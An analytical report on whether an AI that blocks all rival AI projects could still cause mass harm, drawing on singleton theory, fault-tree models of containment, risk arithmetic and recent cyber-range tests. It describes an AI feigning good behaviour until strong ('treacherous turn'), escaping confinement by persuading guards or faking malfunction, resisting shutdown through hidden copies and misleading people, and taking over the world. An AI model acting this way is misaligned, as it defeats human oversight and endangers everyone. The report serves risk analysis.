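# Would an AI that prevents all rival AI still be able to cause catastrophic harm?

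## The question and the ideas it rests on

For about twenty years, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed a future in which one AI, or the group that runs it, prevents everyone else from building a competitor. Some fear that future, while others propose it as a way to make the world safer, because the most dangerous AI may be one that nobody has built yet.

Suppose a company builds an AI more capable than any other, and that AI shuts down every competing project in the world and keeps anyone from starting another. It has then blocked its rivals, meaning that nobody else can build or run an AI that could compete with it. The question is whether the remaining AI could still kill on a large scale, for example by releasing a disease, starting a nuclear war or using chemical weapons.

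### Why anyone would block rivals

The usual reason for preventing rival AI is fear that a later project will be less careful. One team may spend years making sure that its AI has acceptable aims. A second team, in more of a hurry, could then build an equally powerful AI without that work, so the first team's care would only have delayed the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a version of this worry, in which an actor who fails to align a superintelligence, "perhaps due to a lack of caution", could cause a catastrophe. Aligning an AI means making its aims match what people intend. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, defines a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

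This readily suggests that a careful project should use its lead to stop the careless ones. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay on the history of these ideas, the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for this kind of unilateral action.

States may also want to block rivals simply to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, and the plain case looks different from each. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor with a sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else, and so be able to stop all other AI programs by threat or by force. It also assumes that the winner will keep its AI under control. The "extinction" camp expects much the same progress but thinks that humans will no longer be able to steer the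 AI that ends the race. The "replacement" camp thinks that AI will take over a large share of human work without giving anyone such a lead, so in its view the plain case never arises.

Human control would not remove the danger either, because a controlled AI does what its controllers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. The danger from an AI that prevents all rivals can therefore come from its own aims or from the orders of whoever commands it.

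### The singleton

The standard name for this outcome, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

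An AI is only one of the things that could fill this role. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A singleton could even be a set of norms. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can see who follows it, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everybody. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society, it meets the definition even though nobody is in charge.

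A singleton doesn't have to manage daily life. Bostrom allowed for one that contains many different independent people and groups, as a liberal state does. He also allowed for a superintelligent one that its inhabitants would hardly ever notice, because it only enforces a few background conditions such as security. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. One of his examples is an arms race, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced but no side can safely stop alone. A race between AI projects has the same form, which is part of the appeal of a single agency that can end it.

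In the plain case, whether the AI counts as a singleton depends on whether people can still stop it. If its makers can switch it off, it has not prevented every threat to its existence, and they hold the highest authority. If neither they nor any government can, the AI itself is the singleton. Most concern about a dominant AI is about this second situation, and "singleton" below means one AI unless otherwise stated.

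The definition covers who can challenge the agency but not how the agency treats the people under it. Bostrom wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, and he saw advantages in a good one. But the main risk he described was that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." With good enough surveillance and other security technology, a singleton might also last forever. So the fact that an AI is a singleton is no evidence that it is safe, and it makes the consequences of being wrong about its safety worse.

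### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*). The holder of such a lead could use it to build a singleton. A state can hold one as well as an AI can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with the United States and its competitors, defines the advantage as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and adds the condition that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely.

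An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage and not use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of the early Cold War, when for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up, but the idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of dead. The essay's definition therefore requires both ability and will. An actor has a decisive advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to develop more. Having a decisive advantage in this sense is very close to blocking rivals.

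Amadori and colleagues set out the usual explanation of how one project could get so far ahead. It starts from the point at which AI systems do most of the work of AI research. From then on, the quality of the best available AI limits the speed of progress, rather than human researchers. The project with the best AI improves fastest, its next AI is better still, and a small lead grows into one that nobody can close.

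Several people doubt this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. Those who want to race seem to assume that some level gives its owner a decisive advantage over everybody below it, even a competitor just one level behind. But progress may be smoother, so that a very advanced AI might overwhelm opponents who had only today's systems but not an opponent who was slightly behind. Competitors who saw themselves losing might also turn to sabotage or missile strikes. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argued in 2014 that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many separate "modules". There is therefore no one place to improve it, and he could not see how a single project would outpace the rest of the world. In 2015 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stop AI from advancing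 further. His view has since changed, and in a later statement that Amadori and colleagues cite, he gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Smooth progress seems to me the most serious of these objections, because it could hold however capable AI becomes, as long as many projects stay close together. But all of these objections concern whether the plain case will ever arise. Once one AI has stopped the others, it has the lead that the critics thought unlikely, and their arguments give no reason to think it harmless.

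### Capability, access and motive

Deliberate harm requires capability, access and motive together. For an AI, these are what it can do, what it can reach and what it has reason to do. A hospital pharmacist knows which drugs kill and at what dose, and she has the key to the cabinet, but patients are safe with her because she has no reason to poison anyone. A retired colleague may have the same knowledge but no longer has a key, and a visitor who stole the key would not know what to take.

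Good intentions only partly protect against catastrophic harm, because an AI could also cause it by accident. A pharmacist who misreads a label can kill a patient she is trying to cure, and an AI could likewise cause mass death while pursuing an aim that had nothing to do with hurting people.

Research on loss of control over AI makes much the same division. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI systems, loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which builds on theories of human crime, separates misaligned motive (whether a model pursues objectives that diverge from what humans intend) from harm-enabling capability (whether it can carry out the actions those objectives require).

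The separation matters because we can infer little about one of these from another. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. A very capable AI may therefore have harmless or terrible aims, and we can't tell which from its capability.

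Access can also make up for a lack of capability. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI can gain access without escaping confinement. Its owners might put it in charge of a large corporation because that is profitable. Or it might officially only advise but make the decisions in practice, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it.

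### Catastrophe and extinction

Catastrophic harm means death or lasting damage on a global scale. Sotala defines it more specifically as serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with ten million or more deaths. He uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to put human society at risk of such a catastrophe. This requires less than a decisive advantage. For instance, an AI might act too early and kill hundreds of millions of people without gaining power. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since a ruler perhaps has to be safe from every present and future attack. Proof that an AI could not take over the world would therefore not rule out its causing a catastrophe.

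How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI itself. Sotala gives the example of a biological attack, where the better the defences against disease are, the more skill an AI needs to be dangerous.

The claim that an AI could cause human extinction needs its own argument, beyond evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99 of every 100 people would be the worst event in human history, but it would leave about eighty million of the world's roughly eight billion people alive. To cause extinction, an AI would also have to kill the survivors, including those in remote places and shelters, or leave too few of them to recover.

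One catastrophe can lead indirectly to a worse one. Sotala describes a catastrophe that weakens institutions and makes long-term planning harder, so that a later AI project goes out of control and does even more damage. This can't happen if the first AI prevents all rival projects, but other sequences remain possible, such as a second attack by the same AI on a weakened population.

Permanent disempowerment is another distinct outcome. Amadori and colleagues list it beside extinction in their account of the extinction camp because humanity loses control of its future in both cases. But people could live under a singleton that they can never remove and still die at the ordinary rate. That would be a disaster on many views of what matters, but an argument that it will happen does not show that the AI will kill anybody.

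### Three questions in one

With these distinctions in hand, the worry of the people in the plain case comes apart into three questions.

- **Is blocking rivals itself a form of containment?** Containment means a restriction that leaves an AI unable to cause catastrophic harm, whatever it aims at. Somebody who feels safer once the other projects have gone may be right that one source of danger has gone with them. Whether their absence also restricts the AI that remains is a separate matter.
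- **Does the capacity for harm persist?** Even if the absence of rivals restricts nothing, the AI might be harmless for some other reason, for example because it cannot produce a pathogen and has no way to reach a nuclear arsenal. The answer may differ from one weapon to the next, since each calls for its own capabilities and its own access.
- **Can design remove that capacity and leave the power to block?** If engineers could build an AI strong enough to stop every rival project and too weak to do much else, the world would have the protection without the danger. The trouble is that finding hidden projects all over the world, and stopping the ones whose owners resist, takes a good deal of power too, and some of the same abilities may serve for mass harm.

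## Why stopping rivals does not contain the AI that stops them

Whether blocking rivals is itself a form of containment depends largely on how the events in an AI catastrophe combine. Risk analysts typically draw such combinations as a fault tree, a diagram with an accident at the top and the events that combine to cause it below. Logical gates join the events. An AND gate requires all of them to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. A fatal house fire might require a fire AND a sleeping resident AND a dead smoke alarm, while the fire itself could start from a stove OR a cigarette. A working alarm would have prevented the death whatever started the fire, but it would protect only the house it was in.

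Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a tree of this kind for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The tree, ASI-PATH, covers one family of artificial superintelligence (ASI) scenarios, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version builds a more intelligent successor, a process known as takeoff. Eventually one version becomes superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

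### The six conditions

The top of the tree is an AND gate with two branches. An AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, AND its actions must be unsafe, meaning that it uses the advantage to cause the catastrophe. Each branch needs three further conditions, which AND gates also join. For an AI to gain the advantage:

- Superintelligence from takeoff must be possible. Some researchers doubt that people will ever build even a human-level AI, or that such an AI could go on to build better ones.
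- Somebody must create a seed AI.
- Containment must fail.

For its actions to be unsafe:

- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must fail.
- The AI must not make its own goals safe. Some writers expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative by itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued, to the contrary, that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, since an AI that wanted only to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better.
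- Nothing must deter the AI, that is, convince it that causing the catastrophe would be against its own interest.

Catastrophe requires all six, so preventing any one of them is enough to prevent it. The branch about advantage roughly corresponds to capability and access, and the branch about unsafe actions roughly corresponds to motive.

Barrett and Baum build their tree on the assumption that the existence of a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage is not in itself a major global catastrophe, even though humanity would have lost control of its own destiny. They call this position contestable and don't endorse it, but adopt it because much of the literature does and because it is a reasonable starting point. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would need to remove the branch about unsafe actions, because the catastrophe would already have happened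 once the AI had its advantage. The assumption is the right one for the narrower question of mass death.

### What counts as containment in the tree

Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An AI contained in this sense could still cause catastrophic harm, because it could have what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", a lesser lead that is enough to cause ten million deaths. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he points out that an AI could be dangerous through a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, without being superhuman in every field. Barrett and Baum would call such an AI contained as long as it fell short of world domination, so their tree leaves out some catastrophes.

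Barrett and Baum treat confinement and AI enforcement as separate types of containment. Confinement means restrictions built into the AI's own hardware or software, such as a metal box that blocks radio signals, code that keeps the AI from moving physical objects, or a design that can only answer questions. In AI enforcement, one or more AIs prevent other AIs from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Barrett and Baum also discuss limits on takeoff, which keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with AI.

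The paper is not quite consistent about how these measures combine. At one point it says that containment fails if either the takeoff limits or the restraints on the finished superintelligence fail. But its explanation requires both to fail, because the AI must take off and then get past the restraints. The explanation is surely the intended meaning, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent doesn't need restraints designed for a superintelligence.

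The AI may escape those restraints, for example by persuading a guard to let it out or by pretending to malfunction until somebody disables them. Or its developers may never have installed any. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might not know how, might think it pointless, or might want their AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A project that intends its AI to shut down all other AIs fits the last case.

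### Where the blocking AI belongs

An AI that blocks rivals is an enforcer in Barrett and Baum's sense. If a second company has a promising seed AI, the blocking AI acts at the tree's containment condition by keeping the second AI from gaining an advantage. If the blocking is complete, nobody creates the second seed AI at all, so a different condition in the tree is unmet. In both cases, the second AI causes no catastrophe.

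The same tree applies to the blocking AI itself. The AI exists, so takeoff was possible and somebody created the seed. The remaining question is whether it can be contained. Another AI can't contain it, because it has removed every AI strong enough to do so. Confinement can't easily contain it either. An AI able to stop every other project in the world, against the will of the people running them, already has something very close to a decisive strategic advantage, so whatever confinement it started with has failed in Barrett and Baum's sense. All three conditions on the branch about advantage therefore hold. Safe goals or deterrence might still prevent a catastrophe by influencing what the AI chooses to do, but nothing in the tree restricts what it is able to do.

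An AI could block rivals using powers that someone else can withdraw. For example, a group of governments could use an AI to find illegal projects, send their own police to close them, and stop cooperating if they no longer trusted the AI's advice. In that case the governments, rather than the AI, are holding back the rivals, and any containment comes from the governments' ability to refuse. That ability can weaken if nobody dares to go against the AI's advice. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google's strategic adviser AI writes code that people find hard to understand, and the code quietly sabotages other projects until Google is the dominant world power.

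Barrett and Baum write that enforcement requires the AIs with the advantage to be "motivated and able to stop other AIs". They add that in a scenario where the first AI gains a lead and keeps it, its developers must have designed it to stop other AIs. Enforcement therefore depends on the first AI's goals from the start. It can protect the world from a badly designed AI only if somebody has already built a more powerful, well-designed one, so it can't replace the work of making that first AI safe.

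A hostile AI would also stop its rivals. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, describes scenarios in which a single AI rapidly takes over the world, thwarting anyone who tries to shut it down and suppressing potential rival AIs. Observers who saw every competing project fail would therefore learn that the AI was powerful, but little about its intentions. Baum's simplified formula for the risk multiplies the probability that an AI is able to take over by the probability of catastrophe if it is able to. If an AI has already blocked all its rivals, there is little doubt that it is able to take over, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about its goals.

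Blocking rivals does have some benefits for the first AI's own safety. Barrett and Baum's more detailed diagrams include interference by an adversary as one way an AI's goals can become unsafe. Their examples are a rogue member of the research team, a competing team, a misguided governing body and another AI. Blocking rivals removes the competing team and the other AI. It also removes a reason to hurry. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that an AI's goals are safe before anyone launches it, which could cause a delay that is hard to accept when a competitor is close behind. But these benefits come too late for the blocking AI, because its developers had to launch it before it could stop anyone. Barrett and Baum's account of goal safety assumes that humans could not correct an AI's goals after takeoff. If that is right, people could use the time gained to make a later AI safe, but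 they could not repair the first one, and they would need its permission to build the later one.

### Numbers from a disagreement between experts

The original ASI-PATH has no probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some based on a published dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's 2014 book. The two disagreed about three of the six conditions.

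The debate over containment was about whether people would notice an AI's bad values while it was still weak enough to stop. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it knows people would otherwise reprogram it, then strikes once it is strong enough to form a singleton. Goertzel thought an AI of middling intelligence would lie poorly and show its values before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".

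The second dispute was about how hard it would be to give an AI values that people would want. Bostrom thought it would be very hard, since human values are complicated and a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to program. Goertzel drew on Sotala's argument that AIs are getting better at learning complicated things, so human values may be harder to learn than most concepts but still learnable.

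Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about whether an AI that started with bad values would improve them. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve them. Goertzel proposed that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on one system of values, but he granted that these values would be so abstract that they could allow many things people today would find abhorrent.

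Baum and colleagues estimated the probability of failure implied by each man's position, then weighted each position by how plausible they found it.

| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom | Weight given to Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
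| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two probabilities for containment are close together because containment depends on the speed of takeoff as well as the question about lying. For convenience, Baum and colleagues treat the other three conditions as certain, with a probability of 1. Since every gate is an AND, the probability of catastrophe is then the product of the three rows. On Bostrom's figures alone it is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51, and on Goertzel's it is 0.1. With the weights in the table, the rows average 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, which gives about 0.25. Equal weights give about 0.26.

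These figures are illustrative judgements. Baum and colleagues write that they produced the estimates with little effort, mainly for discussion, and that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Both experts could be mistaken. The creation of a seed AI is far from certain, so 0.25 is probably too high. Other plausible positions could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimates are therefore too weak to support quoting 25% as the risk from superintelligence, but they are useful for showing which disagreements affect the result most.

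The same table can be used to estimate the risk when the AI in question is the enforcer, though this calculation is this report's own and not a result of Baum and colleagues. If the AI has already gained its advantage, containment has failed, so the probability of that failure is 1. The risk then rises from 0.25 to about 0.50 with the published weights, from 0.51 to about 0.86 on Bostrom's figures, and from 0.1 to 0.2 on Goertzel's. These are not forecasts, since they are only as reliable as the inputs. But even on Goertzel's more optimistic figures, the risk is twice what it was when containment had an even chance of holding.

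### How strong should confinement be?

Baum and colleagues also used the tree to study how tightly to confine an AI. Strong confinement might mean cutting the AI off from the internet and placing it in a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. This makes containment less likely to fail. But an AI may have to learn what people value by observing them and taking guidance from human trainers, and strong confinement would limit both. It could therefore make it more likely that people fail to give the AI safe goals.

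Bostrom favoured strong confinement, and even suggested a single international project whose scientists would live in isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Goertzel instead wanted an open project, because he thought an AI in close contact with human minds and other AIs would be less likely to develop in an unwanted direction.

Baum and colleagues found that the best strength of confinement depends on the balance between these two effects, which they did not try to measure. The tree multiplies the probabilities, so the proportional change in each one matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tighter confinement cut the chance of a containment failure from 0.5 to 0.3 but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.7. The product would rise from 0.20 to 0.21, so the extra security would slightly increase the risk. Baum and colleagues suggest one possible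 solution, which is to put a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confinement. If the AI could learn enough from that record, strong confinement would probably be better.

An AI built to stop rivals makes the choice harder, because it has to act on the world to do its job. Tight confinement would interfere with blocking rivals as well as with learning. If its developers loosen the confinement so that it can work, they give up much of the protection, and the tree includes no other restraint to replace it.

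### Comparing a world with rivals and a world without

Blocking rival AIs may still be a good idea even if nothing restrains the AI that does it, because the rivals are dangerous too. Anyone choosing between allowing rivals and blocking them should care about the total risk. The comparison below is original arithmetic with invented inputs, meant only to show how these considerations weigh against each other.

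Let u be the chance that the first AI causes a catastrophe if nobody checks it. Let e be the chance that rivals would check it, meaning that they would stop or deter an attack it would otherwise have made. Let r be the chance that some rival causes a catastrophe. In a world with rivals, the first AI causes a catastrophe only if it would do so unchecked and the rivals fail to check it, which has probability u(1 − e). The world escapes if this doesn't happen and no rival causes a catastrophe either. The total risk is therefore

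1 − (1 − u(1 − e))(1 − r).

If blocking is complete and does no harm in itself, it reduces r to zero. It also reduces e to zero, because no rivals are left to do any checking. The total risk is then u.

| First project | u | e | r | Risk with rivals | Risk with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.30 |
| Careless, and rivals provide no check | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

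For the careful project, blocking cuts the total risk by more than half but doubles the risk from the first AI, from 0.05 to 0.10, because nobody is left to check it. The world is safer because the other projects are gone, while the remaining AI is as able to cause a catastrophe as before. An adviser could sensibly recommend blocking on these numbers but would be wrong to call the AI contained. If it were contained, u would be close to zero.

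With the careless project, blocking rivals makes things worse, because they are less dangerous than the first AI and would have had an even chance of stopping it. In the last row, where the rivals have no chance of stopping it, blocking them is better again.

In general, blocking rivals lowers the total risk when r is greater than ue / (1 − u + ue). The numerator is the chance that rivals prevent a catastrophe the first AI would otherwise have caused. The denominator is the chance that the first AI causes no catastrophe when it has rivals. The threshold is about 0.05 for the careful project and about 0.18 for the careless one. If rivals could never check the first AI, the threshold would be zero, and any danger from them would justify blocking. If they could always check it, the threshold would be u, and blocking would make sense only if the rivals together were more dangerous than the first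 AI.

In practice, blocking might miss a hidden project, and trying to shut down a well-defended one might start a war. For the careful project, the benefit of blocking disappears once hidden rivals and the act of blocking together add about a 16% chance of catastrophe to a world that would otherwise have escaped one. The calculation also assumes that the first AI has the same u whether or not it blocks rivals. This may understate the risk of blocking, because an AI may need more power to stop every rival than its developers would otherwise have given it. If that additional power raised the careful project's u from 0.10 to more than 0.24, the whole benefit would be gone.

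### When failures are not independent

The formula multiplies two chances of escape, which is correct only if the first AI's failure and a rival's failure are independent. That is doubtful, because the difficulty of giving an AI good values, on which Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed, is largely the same for every project. Both u and r are high if Bostrom is right about that difficulty, and lower if Goertzel is right.

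Existing language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in three datasets, that almost all pairs of models agree on the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. They were also more strongly correlated between more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different type of architecture may not be enough to remove it.

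AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training text is one likely cause. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the pattern of very confident predictions suggests that some answers had leaked into the training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes from such findings that the number of companies behind a set of models may overstate how different the models are. It also warns that similar AIs may be poor at overseeing one another.

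All of this evidence is about wrong answers to questions, and two models that misjudge the same election need not share a harmful aim. There are no data on catastrophes from which to estimate a correlation directly. I would still not assume independence by default, because most of these systems are trained with the same methods on the same human text.

If the first AI's catastrophe and the rivals' overlap as much as possible, the total risk with rivals is the larger of the two separate risks. If they never coincide, it is the sum. For the careful project, the total is therefore between 0.20 and 0.25, so blocking, at 0.10, is better throughout that range. For the careless project, it is between 0.15 and 0.25, so blocking, at 0.30, is worse throughout. As long as u, e and r keep their values, the amount of overlap can't change which option is better for either project.

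But r may change, because it is the combined risk from all the rivals and so depends on whether their failures are linked. Suppose ten rivals each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 18%. If they share every flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance is 2%. In the careful project's case, the total risk with rivals would then be about 0.07, lower than the 0.10 with blocking. The argument that somebody is bound to make a fatal mistake if enough people try is therefore strong only when their mistakes are independent.

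Shared flaws can also lower e, which favours blocking. The rivals' check matters only when the first AI is about to do something catastrophic, and if the rivals share its defect, they may miss the danger or join in at those times. For the careless project, blocking becomes the better choice once e drops below about 0.26, provided the catastrophes remain independent. If shared flaws mean that the rivals provide no check and fail only when the first AI does, the careless project's total is 0.30 with or without blocking.

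Finally, rivals may raise u. Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. An AI without rivals would not face that pressure, so its u might be lower. For the careless project, blocking would be the safer choice only if competition raised u from 0.30 to more than about 0.44.

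## What an AI must be able to do to stop rival projects

The comparison between a world with rivals and a world without them assumed that the first AI could block rivals. How powerful it would have to be depends on the four jobs involved: finding the other projects, stopping them, continuing to stop new ones as AI gets cheaper to build, and surviving attempts to switch the blocking AI off. People could do some of this work, in which case the AI would need less power of its own. The table shows what abilities the AI would need to do all four jobs against people who resist, and what harm those abilities would permit.

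| Job | Ability it needs | Harm the same ability permits |
|---|---|---|
| Find the projects | Watching data centres, chip sales, electricity use and researchers' messages all over the world | Tracking down opponents, and locating weapons and shelters that states keep hidden |
| Stop them | Breaking into well-defended computer networks, or directing physical force | Disabling power, water, hospitals or military command |
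| Keep stopping them | Permanent surveillance of ever smaller sites, and control over chip-making and research | Holding a population down indefinitely, and preventing anyone from building defences |
| Survive being switched off | Running guarded copies in many places, and foreseeing or misleading people who want to end it | Continuing any other harm after people have noticed it |

The table covers capability and access but leaves motive aside.

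### Finding projects and breaking into them

Today's largest AI projects are hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, that satellite images easily reveal undeclared data centres. A small project may have no such building. It leaves traces in purchases, electricity bills and conversations, so a search for it has to cover people as well as places. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. They also think AI might locate the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers rely on keeping hidden.

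Once somebody has found a rival project, a court order is enough to stop it if its owners obey the law, and this takes no help from an AI. Stopping the project is harder if its owner refuses to comply, especially if the owner is a government. The main option then, other than an armed attack, is to break into the project's computers and damage its work.

The best public evidence on that ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range.

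The Zero Energy range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models began without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every run.

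The successful attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, attacks on a thousand equally difficult networks would cost $168,000 in computing. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

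A real AI company would be a harder target than Zero Energy, which had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching the network or responding to the attack. One group of Windows security features was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse such work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A company that expected an attack on its AI project would presumably have such a team, with its own AI models to help.

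Breaking in also wouldn't be enough to end a rival project, because a company with good backups could lose a month of work and carry on. The attacker would have to return each time the company rebuilt, or destroy so much equipment that the owners gave up. Zero Energy did not test either approach.

An AI that could defeat the best-defended AI companies in the world would probably find many power and water systems easier to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such systems running for years or even decades on software with known flaws, because the operators can't interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If these systems are easier targets, anyone who builds an AI that can defeat those companies has also built one that can disrupt essential services.

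The results also bear on how large a lead the blocking AI would need. The critics of racing discussed earlier doubt that an AI one step ahead could overwhelm a competitor just behind it. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, one step ahead, succeeded every time. But the range was a fixed target, and a rival that used its own AI for defence would be improving its network at the same time. AISI has published no test of one recent model attacking a network that another defends.

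### Rivals a few months behind

An AI would have little time to start blocking rival projects. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that anyone can download and run the model. The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From January to May 2026, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on the index by an average of four months.

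The gap in cyber skills is somewhat larger. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, for the newer GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. The three bodies used different tests.

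Developers of closed models are also only months apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. The ten best, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best available model was improving by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the gap between the best and tenth-best models was less than five months of progress.

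If an AI becomes capable enough to block its rivals, several other projects would probably reach the same level within a year. The leading AI would have to finish the first two jobs before then, or face opponents with the same abilities. It would also have to deal with models that are already public. Nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and Epoch reported in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, the leading AI may therefore have to search home computers.

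### Projects that need fewer chips every year

The third job gets harder with time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about 6.

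Their method separates the effect of better techniques from the effect of more computing power. They assume that

C = k ln F + b,

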